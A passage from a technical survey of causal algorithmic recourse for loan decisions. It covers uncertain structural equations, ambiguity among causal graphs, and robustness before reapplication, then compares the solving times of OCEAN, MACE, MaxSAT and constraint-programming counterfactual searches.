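The guarantee increases the cost of the raise from 0.133 to 0.167, still below the 0.20 for saving $5,000. If the lower end of the range were below 13 per cent, the raise would have to exceed $15,000 and saving would have the lower cost. Saving $5,000 works whatever the share is, because savings have no descendants. Actions on features near the end of the causal chain rely on fewer equations, so uncertainty about the equations favours them.

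When the downstream effect works against the applicant, the upper end of the range determines how large a change is needed. In the cash loan that depends on income minus expenditure, a person who spends between 30 and 60 per cent of any extra income may keep only 40 per cent of it, so they need a rise of 1 / (2 × 0.4) = 1.25 to guarantee approval. If the range reaches 100 per cent, no rise in income can guarantee approval.

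The range also has to hold for this applicant, not just for people on average. If people save 30 per cent of a raise on average but some save nothing, a $12,500 raise would not be enough for those who save nothing.

### Two models that fit the same data

An average effect can be known exactly and still not settle what will happen to one person. Plečko and colleagues show this with a yes-or-no feature X and a score W that depends on it. Suppose that X records whether an applicant has taken a training course, which half of people have, and that the bank approves anyone with a score of at least 1. The noise follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. There are two candidate models:

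- In the additive model, W := X + noise for everyone.
- In the reversing model, W := noise for people without the course and W := 1 − noise for people with it.

A bell curve around 0 is symmetric, so noise and minus noise have the same distribution. The two models therefore match on the distribution of scores among people with the course and among people without it. Both also predict that, in a randomised trial, the bank would approve 16 per cent of people without the course and 50 per cent of people with it.

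Suppose an applicant without the course has a score of 0.5, and therefore noise of 0.5. In the additive model the course raises their score to 1.5 and the bank approves, but in the reversing model their score stays at 0.5 and the bank refuses. If the applicant's score is −0.5 instead, the course raises it to 0.5 in the additive model and the bank refuses, but to 1.5 in the reversing model and the bank approves. No number of records or trials of this kind would show which model is right.

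The models also give different shares of refused applicants whom the course would help, 41 per cent in the additive model and 59 per cent in the reversing model. These are the lowest and highest shares possible in any model that fits the trial. The bank approves 16 per cent of people without the course and 50 per cent with it, so at least 50 − 16 = 34 per cent of everybody must gain approval through the course, and at most 50 per cent can. Dividing both by the 84 per cent whom the bank refuses without the course gives 41 and 59 per cent.

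Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove the general result with a similar pair of models. If the features a person acts on have descendants, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. Even the true equations may not be enough. In one of their cases, a person's present values imply only that a noise term is above 0, so the person's outcome after the intervention could be any of several values.

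Ordinary records rule out some equations. If savings are 30 per cent of salary plus noise, savings vary by the same amount at every salary. If each person saves their own fixed share of salary, savings vary more among people who earn more. A lender could tell from its records which of these two equations fits better, and so whether a $10,000 raise or a $9,375 raise is the better estimate. It could rule out a reversing version of either equation only by assuming that people who save more than their peers at one salary would also do so at another.

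### Averaging over possible equations

Since success cannot be guaranteed, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that succeed with high probability. They assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature. Their method for individuals also assumes additive Gaussian noise, but it does not assume a particular form for each equation.

For the shape they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. After fitting, it gives a predicted value for each input and a measure of the uncertainty, which is small where there are many records and large where there are few. The method works out a distribution for the person's noise term, draws many possible values for each descendant in the order of the arrows, and runs the decision model on every resulting profile. An action is acceptable if

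average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score,

where the model approves at 0.5 and γ sets the margin. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score has to be at least 0.6. With γ = 0, the average only has to reach the threshold.

The curve's value and the noise term have to add up to the person's actual value, so the uncertainties about them are closely related, but the paper's formula treats them as unrelated. For someone who changes nothing, the formula would still treat savings as uncertain, even though the bank can already see them. The method is therefore more cautious than necessary when the recommended changes are small.

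Karimi and colleagues tested the method on three small artificial data sets and on artificial loan data with seven features, using 100 runs for each. The table shows how often the recommended action worked under the true equations. The last column gives the average size of the action on the loan data, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Method | Linear data | Curved data, additive noise | Non-additive noise | Loan data | Cost, loan data |
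|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted straight lines | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fitted curves (kernel regression) | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process with margin | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7 |

The loan figures are for a logistic regression. The fitted lines and curves did much better on the loan problem when the decision model was a neural network (80 and 87 per cent) or a random forest (94 and 92 per cent). Their poor results with the logistic regression are understandable, because a search for the lowest-cost action stops exactly at the approval threshold, where even a slight overestimate of a helpful side effect leads to a refusal. The Gaussian process avoided this, but its actions cost 14 per cent more than the best possible action.

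### Average effects on similar people

The last row of the table comes from a method that makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would turn out on average for people who share the person's values on every feature the action cannot affect, without working out the person's own noise terms. For each descendant, the method needs only the feature's distribution given the values of its parents, which Karimi and colleagues learn with a variational autoencoder.

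In the loan example, the similar people are everyone who earns the new salary. If the method required success only on average, the raise would be $15,000, the same as under the penalty of Mahajan and colleagues, because both leave out the applicant's noise term. Savings in this group have a standard deviation of $4,500, so a margin of one standard deviation would increase the raise to $24,000.

The matching has to leave out everything that the action can change. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves anyone with at least three of four yes-or-no features. Only people with the first feature can have the third, and half of them do. An applicant with none of the four obtains the first and fourth. If an analyst looks at people who have the first and fourth but, like the applicant, lack the second and third, the lender refuses all of them because they have only two features.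 But the applicant lacked the third feature only because they lacked the first. Once they have the first, they have a one-half chance of also having the third and being approved.

The choice between the two methods depends partly on what the noise terms represent. If they mostly stand for lasting traits of the person, Karimi and colleagues recommend the individual-level method. If they include circumstances that may differ at the next application, the method that averages over similar people may be more suitable. An analyst can use one method for some features and the other for the rest.

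### Hidden common causes

Both methods can fail if a hidden factor affects several features. Suppose family wealth increases both salary and savings, and the bank has no record of it. In the data, savings may still rise by $0.30 for each extra dollar of salary, but part of that increase comes from wealth, which a raise does not change. Karimi and colleagues mention bounding the size of causal effects as one way to deal with this, and leave it to later research.

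A rough limit on a hidden factor can be almost as useful as a measurement of it, as the loan example shows. If wealth pushes salary and savings in the same direction, and a raise never reduces savings, then the applicant saves between 0 and 30 per cent of a raise. The smallest raise guaranteed to work is then $25,000, the same as in the independent search, and the best guaranteed plan is to save $5,000. If an expert can also say that wealth accounts for at most a third of the slope, then the applicant saves at least 20 per cent of a raise, and a $12,500 raise is enough.

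In the course example, a hidden factor such as motivation might affect both who takes the course and how well they score. The scores of people who took it would then give no certain information about people who did not, and the course could help anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of refused applicants. A randomised trial with the results given above would again narrow this range to between 41 and 59 per cent.

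Karimi and colleagues also mention the option of recommending only actions whose effects an analyst can still work out from the data. Actions on features without descendants always qualify.

### Arrows that the data leave open

Sometimes an analyst knows which features are directly linked but not which one affects the other. Suppose that salary is linked to savings and savings to debt. Three graphs fit the same data: salary affects savings, which affect debt; debt affects savings, which affect salary; or savings affect both of the others. In all three, salary and debt are correlated overall but unrelated among people with the same savings, so the graphs form a Markov equivalence class. In the fourth graph, salary and debt both affect savings and are unrelated overall, so an analyst can distinguish it from the others using data. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they have the same links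 and the same places where two unlinked features both affect a third.

Researchers draw the whole class as one diagram, with an arrow where all the graphs agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ. Knowing the direction of one arrow can determine the direction of others. If an expert says that salary affects savings, then savings must affect debt, because the opposite arrow would create the fourth graph.

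Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, determine what can be inferred from such a diagram about the effects of one feature on another. They study fairness, where a model should not use features that depend on sex or race, but an adviser also needs to know which features an action would affect. For any given feature, each other feature is a descendant in all the graphs the diagram allows, in some of them, or in none. Acting on the given feature is certain not to change those that are descendants in none.

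A feature can be a certain descendant of the starting feature even when every line from the starting feature is plain. Suppose that salary has plain lines to savings and to home value, which have no link to each other, and that both point to a credit score. The two lines can't both point to salary, because the data would have revealed two unlinked features pointing to the same one. So salary affects at least one of them, and through it the credit score. Zuo and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact test. They also show that the uncertainty disappears if the starting feature has no causes among the others, as is usually true of sex or birthplace. Every line from it must then point outwards, and the directions of the lines further along follow by the same rule. These methods identify which features change but not by how much.

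### One action for every graph

Li and colleagues search for an action that works whichever graph in the class is the true one. They fit Gaussian-process equations to each graph separately and use the same margin as Karimi and colleagues. The task is to

minimise cost(a)

subject to average score − 0.5 − γ × standard deviation ≥ 0, in every graph.

The search adjusts an action step by step to reduce the sum of its cost and a penalty that depends mostly on the graphs where the action does worst. It then tests each candidate on new random draws for every graph and returns the one with the lowest cost among those that pass.

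Sometimes no action works in every possible graph. Suppose the applicant can change only feature A, the model uses only feature B, and an undirected edge connects the two. In some possible graphs B affects A, so changing A changes neither B nor the decision. The requirement therefore rules out every action, even if A affects B in reality.

Li and colleagues also offer a weaker requirement. Each graph has a weight, and an action has to work in graphs that make up a set share of the total weight. They count the graphs where the action works instead of averaging the scores, because a very high score in one graph could hide refusals in others.

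A star-shaped example with 20 features, in which the centre is linked to each of the other 19, shows how quickly the full requirement can rule out advice. The class contains 20 graphs, one for each feature that could be the origin of all the arrows. The applicant can change only the centre. If the centre is the origin, the change spreads to all 19 others. If an outer feature is the origin, the change spreads to all the others except that one. The score depends on six of the outer features, and if one particular feature among these does not change, the whole benefit is cancelled. The table shows how many of 100 applicants received an action as the researchers added graphs.

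| Graphs considered | Action works in all | Works in 90% | Works in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 17 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| 18 | 38 | 66 | 100 |
| 19 | 9 | 38 | 95 |
| 20 | 0 | 38 | 95 |

An exact solver confirmed that no suitable action existed for the people who received none. Every action in the table also worked in the true graph, whose origin was the centre. But Li and colleagues designed the example and chose the order of the graphs, so it shows that these results are possible but not how common they are.

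### When a weaker requirement helps

In chains of 20 features, each linked to the next, the weaker requirement led to fewer working actions. The class again contains 20 graphs, and the applicants could change only the two features at the ends. Of 1,000 refused applicants, 341 received an action that worked in every graph, and 251 of these actions worked under the true equations. When an action had to work in only 80 per cent of the graphs, 436 applicants received one, but only 184 of these actions worked under the true equations.

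The structure of the chain explains this result. Changing the feature at one end affects the other features only if all the arrows lead away from it, which is true in one of the 20 graphs. Even if the applicant changes both ends, at least 18 graphs predict no side effects. The 80 per cent rule requires an action to work in only 16 graphs, so it gives the same advice as a search that treats the features as independent. In the true graph, the arrows did lead away from one end, so changing that feature had side effects.

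Results from using one randomly chosen graph for each applicant support this explanation. This method returned 433 actions, of which 181 worked, almost the same as with the 80 per cent rule. On a smaller problem with three features, the full requirement was clearly worthwhile. It returned 906 actions, of which 896 worked, while the random graph returned 945, of which 557 worked.

The loan data gave the opposite result to the chains. The directions of the arrows between education and income and between loan amount and duration were unknown, which gave a class of four graphs. Li and colleagues also tried a wider set of eight, in which the arrow between income and savings could point either way too. When applicants could increase their savings directly, at least 92 per cent of them received an action under either requirement, and nearly all of these actions worked. The table shows the results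 when applicants could not increase their savings directly.

| Graphs | Share of graphs where the action must work | Applicants with an action, of 1,000 | Actions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | All | 200 | 186 |
| Four | Half | 225 | 191 |
| Eight | All | 19 | 17 |
| Eight | 60% (five graphs) | 31 | 29 |
| Eight | Half (four graphs) | 202 | 186 |

With eight graphs, relaxing the requirement to half of them increased the number of successes from 17 to 186. This is probably because income affects savings in only four of the graphs, including the true one. An action that relies on a higher income increasing savings passes if four graphs are enough but fails if five are required.

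An expert who knew that income affects savings could have reduced the eight graphs to four. Requiring recourse to work under all four would then have produced the same 186 successes, without the risk that it works under half of the graphs but not the true one.

Poorly chosen weights can also lead to actions that fail. On other 20-feature chains, Li and colleagues gave 80 per cent of the weight to a wrong graph, chosen because it was optimistic. With a required share of 80 per cent, 258 of the 500 applicants received an action, up from 205 under equal weights, but only 38 of the actions worked, down from 162. When the true graph had the extra weight, all 236 actions worked. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each action with the graphs in which it fails.

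### Changes before the next application

Even with a complete causal model, advice can fail if the person's circumstances change before they reapply. Small changes matter because the minimum-cost action only just secures approval. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proves that, under common assumptions about costs and with additive noise, this action fails for some person whose features differ from the applicant's by an arbitrarily small amount. The remedy is to require the action to work for everyone within a set distance of the applicant. In the loan example, suppose that salary could turn out up to $1,000 lower, and savings up to $500 lower for reasons other than salary. The lower salary would reduce savings by another $300, so the total could fall by 1,000 + 5 × 800 = $5,000. A raise of $12,000 would be enough to make up for this.

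Larger changes call for a probability. Plečko and colleagues divide each noise term into a part that stays with the person and a part that changes. In their exam example,

score := office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where office hours count 1 if the student attends and 0 if not, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. If all the noise stayed fixed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1 and the student would pass. If ability stays the same but stress and sleep are new, the chance of passing is one half. The same student would have a 29 per cent chance of passing the second exam without attending, so part of the apparent benefit of the advice is luck. For a student who scored −1, fixed noise means certain failure, while new stress and sleep give a 36 per cent chance of passing.

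These probabilities use only the score. If someone also knew that the student's ability was one standard deviation above average, the chance of passing after a first score of 0 would be 92 per cent. (The paper prints 76 per cent because its calculation counts ability once instead of twice.)

### Linking the old noise to the new

Plečko and colleagues assume post-recourse stability so that they can use old records. Under this assumption, features that the action cannot affect keep their noise, while those it can affect keep only the lasting part of their noise, and the changing part comes from the same distribution as before. Old records of people with a given salary then show the possible savings of applicants who reach that salary. The assumption fails if students sleep badly before a second exam, or do better on it because they have taken it before.

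The method then links the person's old position to their new one. It first finds the person's quantile, the share of people with the same parent values who have a lower value. If savings at each salary follow a bell curve around 30 per cent of salary, with a standard deviation of $4,500, the loan applicant's $25,000 is at the 71st percentile for a salary of $75,000. Plečko and colleagues link the old and new quantiles with a rule called Frank's copula, which has one setting, Kendall's τ. With τ = 1 the new quantile equals the old one, with τ = 0 they are unrelated, and in between, a higher τ keeps them closer. The method draws many new quantiles, converts each into savings at the new salary and counts how often the bank would approve.

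The table shows the results of this calculation for the loan applicant.

| τ | Chance that a $10,000 raise is enough | Raise that gives a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 0.9 | 50% | $11,450 |
| 0.5 | 45% | $18,500 |
| 0 | 29% | $26,500 |

A small change in the noise cuts the chance that the cheapest action works to one half, because the applicant's savings are about as likely to end up slightly below $28,000 as slightly above. Adding a modest margin restores most of the lost chance at τ = 0.9, but not at τ = 0. Saving $5,000 works for every τ if the applicant's salary stays the same.

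An analyst cannot estimate τ from ordinary records because they show each person only once, so Plečko and colleagues run the method with several values of τ. For applicants in the FICO home-equity data, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 widened the range of predicted scores, as expected.

### Which gaps more data can close

The kind of data matters more than the amount. The table is for trials that measure each person once, after researchers have assigned them to act or not.

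| What the analyst does not know | More ordinary records | A randomised trial | The same people before and after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of an average effect, with known arrows and no hidden cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The size of an average effect, with a hidden common cause | No | Yes | Yes, for people like those who act |
| The direction of an arrow within an equivalence class | No | Yes | Yes |
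| How one person will differ from the average | No | No | Yes, as a probability |
| How much of the noise changes | No | No | Yes |

The chain experiment shows which gaps in the causal model more records can close. Li and colleagues first estimated the equations from only 128 records. When they supplied exact equations, every action that passed in all 20 graphs worked, so the full requirement had failed earlier because of estimation errors that more records would reduce. The 80 per cent rule still failed about two thirds of the time with exact equations, because no number of records can show which graph in the equivalence class is right. Extra assumptions can identify the right graph, such as those DirectLiNGAM makes about linear equations and the shape of the noise. In the loan experiment, more records would help rule out some graphs, because reversing the arrow between income and savings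 gives a graph outside the equivalence class.

If the noise stayed the same, records of the same people before and after they act would distinguish the two models of the training course. People who scored 0.5 before the course would score 1.5 after it in the additive model and 0.5 again in the reversing model. In copula terms, τ is 1 in the additive model and −1 in the reversing model. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Karimi and colleagues, which concerns what would have happened to a person at the original moment, whereas Plečko and colleagues predict the second application, which a lender can observe.

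They estimate τ from such pairs and test whether Frank's copula fits. In a simulation based on the FICO data, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs, the test behaved correctly when the copula was true. It usually detected the poor fit when everyone's new quantile was at least as high as their old one. For such cases they also have a method without a copula, which predicts each new value from the old value and from its parents' old and new values. With 10,000 ordinary records and pairs for everyone refused, this method's predictions were closer to the truth than those of the copula or of a method that ignored the old values.

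The methods allow for the fact that lenders can collect such pairs only from people they refused. They also allow for some of those people never acting, as long as the recorded features explain who does. If the people who follow the advice are more determined than the rest in ways the record does not show, their results would overstate everyone else's chances.

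## What each kind of knowledge costs to compute

It usually takes longer to find an action that has to work in every possible graph, or for many possible noise terms, than one that relies on a single model. Some kinds of causal knowledge add one row to an integer program, while others make the program many times larger. Solving time also depends on how the analyst writes the program.

### What makes a search slow

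If an applicant can either act or not act on each of 30 features, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. Mixed-integer linear programs are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them without the work growing explosively with size. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many of these problems are still manageable in practice. Since the early 2000s, solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster through better algorithms and hardware.

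A solver rarely has to examine every combination. If the lower bounds it computes are close to the true minimums, it discards most branches early. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that this closeness, called the tightness of the relaxation, often predicts a problem's difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints does.

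The loan example shows the effect. The program with a switch z and a constant M of 40,000 has a lower limit of 0, although the best plan costs 0.133. An analyst can write the same choice more tightly by splitting the raise into s₀, which counts if savings follow salary, and s₁, which counts if the applicant sets savings directly. The change the applicant makes to savings is v₁:

v = 0.3s₀ + v₁

0 ≤ s₀ ≤ 50,000(1 − z) and 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ 50,000z

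−25,000z ≤ v₁ ≤ 25,000z

The objective penalizes s₀ + s₁ and the size of v₁. If z is 0, then s₁ and v₁ must be 0 and savings follow salary. If z is 1, then s₀ must be 0 and the applicant chooses v₁ freely. Without the whole-number requirement, the minimum is now 0.133, for a $10,000 raise. This is the true answer, so the solver can stop without branching, even though this version has more variables.

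Sparsity also affects solving time. Each row of a program has a coefficient for every variable, and most of them are usually 0. Solvers store and process only the non-zero ones. They solve a new linear program at each branch, and each takes less time when fewer coefficients are non-zero.

### How a forest becomes an integer program

A linear decision model adds one row to the program. A random forest adds far more, since 100 trees with five levels of splits have up to 3,100 splits and 3,200 leaves. Earlier programs used a binary variable for each leaf and for each interval between a feature's split levels. Parmentier and Vidal's program, OCEAN, needs only one binary variable for each level of each tree, or 500 here.

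One variable per level is enough because a person's path meets only one split on each level. Let λ be 1 if the path turns left at a given level and 0 if it turns right, and let y be 1 for each node on the path. For each level, the program requires

Σ y(left branches) ≤ λ

Σ y(right branches) ≤ 1 − λ,

where the sums cover all the splits on that level. The values at two branches add up to the value at their split, as in the isolation forest, so if λ is 1 at the top level, the right branch has a y of 0 and the left branch a y of 1. The same reasoning applies at each level down to a single leaf. Parmentier and Vidal prove that y is therefore always 0 or 1, even though the program allows fractions, so the solver never has to branch on it. The program then adds up the votes of the leaves on the paths and requires the wanted decision to win.

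The paths also have to agree on the person's features. Suppose the trees split salary at $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and salaries go up to $150,000. OCEAN writes

salary = 60,000μ₀ + 20,000μ₁ + 20,000μ₂ + 50,000μ₃

1 ≥ μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ ≥ 0.

The μ values don't have to be whole numbers. A salary of $85,000, for example, has μ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 0.25 and μ₃ = 0. If a path turns right at $80,000, the program requires μ₁ to be 1 and μ₂ to be at least slightly above 0, so the salary must exceed $80,000. If the path turns left there, μ₂ must be 0. If the path through one tree turns left at $80,000 and the path through another turns right at $100,000, μ₂ must be 0 and μ₃ must be positive. The program excludes this pair of paths because μ₃ can't exceed μ₂.

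Each split adds only a few non-zero terms to OCEAN's program, so the number of terms grows in proportion to the number of splits. In earlier programs, it could grow with the square of the number of splits. On the Adult income data, with 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN had 18,330 non-zero terms and an earlier integer program had 163,605. At depth 8, OCEAN had 127,755 and the earlier program had 3,223,586. Parmentier and Vidal also prove that OCEAN's relaxation is at least as tight as the earlier program's.

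### Turning the search into logic

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use a satisfiability solver instead. Their tool, MACE, translates the decision model into a logical formula. Suppose a tree approves anyone who earns more than $80,000, and approves other people only if they have more than $30,000 in savings. The formula has one clause for each leaf:

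(salary > 80,000 and approved)

or (salary ≤ 80,000 and savings > 30,000 and approved)

or (salary ≤ 80,000 and savings ≤ 30,000 and refused).

A common neural-network unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. As a formula, this is "(output = input and input ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and input < 0)". MACE uses "and" to join the model's formula to other conditions. One requires the decision to be the wanted one, another limits the distance from the person's present profile to at most δ, and others can express rules, such as that age must not decrease.

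The solver determines only whether the conditions can all hold, so MACE finds the nearest counterfactual by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. In the independent version of the loan example, the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.20. The solver finds a solution at δ = 0.5 and at 0.25 but none at 0.125 or 0.1875, so the distance must be between 0.1875 and 0.25. Ten checks reduce the range to less than 0.001, and 17 reduce it to less than 0.00001. Each negative answer proves that no counterfactual exists within that distance, so MACE returns a guaranteed lower limit on the distance with its answer.

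MACE can handle any model that the analyst can write as a simple program, but the search time varies widely with the type of model. On the Adult data, with a precision of 0.001 and the sum of absolute changes as the distance, a search took on average 3.6 seconds for a logistic regression, 9.6 seconds for a decision tree and 56 seconds for a random forest. For a neural network with two layers of ten units, it took about nine and a half hours. Karimi and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and expected specialised tools for neural networks to be faster.

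### The 2021 comparison

Parmentier and Vidal timed OCEAN against MACE and the earlier integer program, which they reimplemented. They used 20 refused people from each data set and forests of 100 trees with depth 5, and stopped any method that took more than 900 seconds. The table gives the average time per person in seconds.

| Data set | Features | MACE | Earlier integer program | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
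| Adult income | 11 | 20.6 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
| Credit-card default | 14 | 41.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS (pretrial bail) | 5 | 15.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| German credit | 9 | 19.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Online news | 47 | Over 900 | Over 900 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 30 | Over 900 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spam | 57 | Over 900 | Over 900 | 2.7 |
| Student performance | 30 | Over 900 | 69.6 | 1.1 |

The earlier program was slightly faster on COMPAS, which has only five features, so OCEAN's speed advantage appears mainly with many features and split levels. With 500 trees, OCEAN's average times ranged from 8 to 83 seconds.

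The tests also included a heuristic that adjusts features tree by tree. Heuristics are usually faster but do not guarantee the best answer. This one took longer than OCEAN on every data set where it found counterfactuals, and they were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far from the original input as necessary. It found none for the spam and student data.

MACE's counterfactuals for the credit-card data were 1.2 times as far away as necessary, probably because a precision of 0.001 is coarse when the nearest counterfactual is very close. Karimi and colleagues' experiments support this. For a decision tree on credit-card data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 66 per cent closer than the nearest suitable real record at a precision of 0.001, and 96 per cent closer at 0.00001. The extra precision raised the average computing time from 7.6 to 18.5 seconds.

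### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Two other kinds of solver have since become competitive. In 2025, Raevskaya and Lehtonen applied MaxSAT, which extends satisfiability with soft conditions that a solution may break for a penalty. Hard conditions describe the forest and the wanted decision, and soft conditions penalize moving away from the present profile. If the applicant earns $75,000 and the trees split at $80,000 and $100,000, crossing $80,000 adds a penalty of 5,000 and crossing $100,000 adds another 20,000, so the total penalty equals the distance from the applicant's present income to the last threshold crossed.

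*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) introduced CPCF, which uses constraint programming. A constraint-programming solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and, after each choice, deletes the values that have become impossible. CPCF represents salary by the interval between two split levels, because every salary in an interval takes the same path through every tree. The analyst computes the distance to each interval in advance, so CPCF can use squared distances as easily as absolute ones. Squared distances turn OCEAN into a quadratic program, which takes longer to solve.

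Khouna and colleagues compared the four methods on ten data sets, with 250 searches for each combination of data set and model. MaxSAT was fastest for forests in which each tree casts one whole vote, because reaching the wanted decision then requires only counting votes. MaxSAT needs much larger formulas when trees give fractional scores. CPCF was fastest for these forests and for boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. OCEAN took about as long as CPCF to solve those models but longer to build its program, so it suits a lender that can reuse one program for many applicants. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

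The paper also measures how using an isolation forest to require plausible answers affects computing time. The table gives the median seconds per person for forests with fractional scores.

| Data set | CPCF | CPCF with plausibility | OCEAN | OCEAN with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 27.0 |
| COMPAS | 2.0 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 48.4 |
| German credit | 3.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 50.7 |
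| Online news | 6.3 | 21.6 | 41.9 | 132.5 |
| Spam | 11.6 | 43.4 | 61.9 | 106.7 |

OCEAN's times are much longer than in 2021, but it did not necessarily become slower, because the newer figures include the time to build the program and Khouna and colleagues used stricter numerical tolerances. Across all ten data sets, the plausibility requirement multiplied OCEAN's time by 1.7 to 5.3 and CPCF's by 2.4 to 11.4, although CPCF remained faster.

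The 2026 comparison included no limits on what people can change and no rules linking features, so its timings show how long a search takes without causal knowledge. Khouna and colleagues leave causal rules to future work and suggest that constraint programming could represent them efficiently.

### What each kind of knowledge adds

The table shows how each kind of knowledge changes an integer program. The entries on density come from measured times, and most of the others follow from the size of the program.

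| Knowledge | Addition to the program | Likely effect on solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Age cannot fall, or birthplace is fixed | A smaller range for one feature | Often shorter |
| Savings rise by 20 to 40 per cent of a raise | Two rows | Small |
| A doctorate requires a bachelor's degree | One row | Small, sometimes shorter |
| If education rises, age rises by at least two years | One yes-or-no variable and two rows | Small for a few rules |
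| The new profile resembles real data | The paths through a second forest | 1.2 to 5 times as long for OCEAN in 2021, 1.7 to 5.3 times in 2026 |
| Linear structural equations, with actions that add to a feature | One equation for each affected feature | Small |
| The same equations, with actions that replace them | Also a switch for each feature and rows that turn its equation off | Grows with the number of switches, especially if M is large |
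| The order of the changes | A new set of yes-or-no variables for every step | Often many times as long |
| Several possible causal graphs | New equations and a new test of the decision for every graph | Grows with the number of graphs |
| An effect learned by a forest or neural network | A representation of that model | Depends on the learned model's size |
| Curved or probabilistic equations | Non-linear constraints, straight-line approximations or random draws | Often much longer |

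For example, a lender might use 20 features and a forest of 100 trees with depth 5. Twelve of the features have causal parents, and the applicant can also set them directly. OCEAN needs 500 yes-or-no variables for the paths, and the intervention switches add only 12. If each feature has 50 permitted changes, an ordered plan with four steps needs 4 × 20 × 50 = 4,000 indicators. This is consistent with the long solving times of OrdCE, the ordering method of Kanamori and colleagues.

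Suppose the applicant needs one action that works in 20 possible graphs. The action produces a different profile in each graph, and each profile takes its own path through the forest, so the program needs 20 × 500 = 10,000 yes-or-no variables for the paths. With a linear decision model, each graph would add only constraints, and all the graphs could share the same 12 switches. If the action has to work in only 80 per cent of the graphs, the program also needs an indicator for each graph to count the successes.

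### Many graphs and uncertain equations

The number of graphs can become the main computational problem. A chain of 20 features has only 20 possible graphs, but if all the features are directly linked and the data do not settle any direction, the equivalence class contains one graph for every ordering of the features. Ten features then give 3,628,800 graphs, and at a hundredth of a second per graph, testing one action on all of them would take about ten hours.

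Li and colleagues use gradient search instead of an integer program, but they still fit and check every graph. On their loan data, doubling the number of graphs from four to eight increased the time for 100 people from 68 to 143 seconds when applicants could increase their savings directly. The 68 seconds include fitting all eight graphs, so the true increase is slightly larger. Allowing an action to fail in some graphs saved almost no time, since the method has to test every graph to count the failures.

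Uncertainty about each equation added more time than the extra graphs did. On chains of 20 features, searching for actions for 100 people took 8 seconds with fitted straight lines and 403 seconds with Gaussian processes, which require many random draws for each graph and candidate action. The 403 seconds also include the final checks, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference. An analyst could keep an integer program linear by drawing 100 possible sets of equations and requiring the action to work in 90 of them, but each draw would enlarge the program as much as another graph would.

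Gradient search also does not guarantee the lowest-cost action. Li and colleagues compared their gradient search with exact linear and integer programs on problems with known linear equations. With three features, 950 of 1,000 people had an action that worked in every graph. The gradient search found one for all but 33 of them, but half of the actions it found cost at least 20 per cent more than necessary. With 20 features, it found one for all 363 people who had such an action, and the median excess cost was 4 per cent.

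### Constraints that shorten the search

Adding knowledge can also make a program easier to solve. If sex is fixed, only one branch of each split on sex is open, so the solver can ignore everything below the other branch. If the applicant in the earlier example can act on at most two of the 12 features with switches, adding one row for that limit reduces the possible sets of features to act on from 4,096 to 79.

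A constraint can help the solver even if it excludes no answers. In CPCF, the links between paths and features already ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, but Khouna and colleagues also add this as a separate constraint because it lets the solver delete impossible values sooner.

These gains are more likely when a rule involves few features and takes effect early. If the solver sets education to a master's degree, the education rule immediately rules out the applicant's present age. A weak limit on a sum of 20 features may rule out nothing until the solver has set almost all of them.

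### Reachable sets

Each of these programs contains both the rules and the decision model, so a lender that replaces its model has to solve them again for everyone. Kothari and colleagues separate the two by first computing a reachable set for each person, which contains every profile the person can reach under the rules. They then run the model on each profile. If it approves at least one, the person has recourse. If it refuses all of them, this proves that no permitted action works.

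An integer program builds the set. It finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting profile to the set, forbids that action and solves again. The set is complete when no permitted action remains. This process does not use the decision model, so the lender can use the same set to test any number of models, including ones too complicated to write as constraints. People who differ only in features that cannot change can share a set, apart from the values of those features.

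The list grows exponentially with the number of features. To limit the work, Kothari and colleagues divide the features into groups that no rule connects and list the combinations for each group separately. Suppose three groups have 10, 20 and 30 possible combinations. The integer program finds 60 combinations in total, and the computer combines them into 6,000 profiles. A rule that links the first two groups merges them into one group with up to 200 combinations, so the integer program may have to find as many as 230. Each causal link can therefore make the list take more work to build, even though it usually makes the final list shorter.

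A lender can also stop early if a partial list contains an approved profile, because that profile shows the person has recourse. Otherwise the question stays open and the lender needs the full list.

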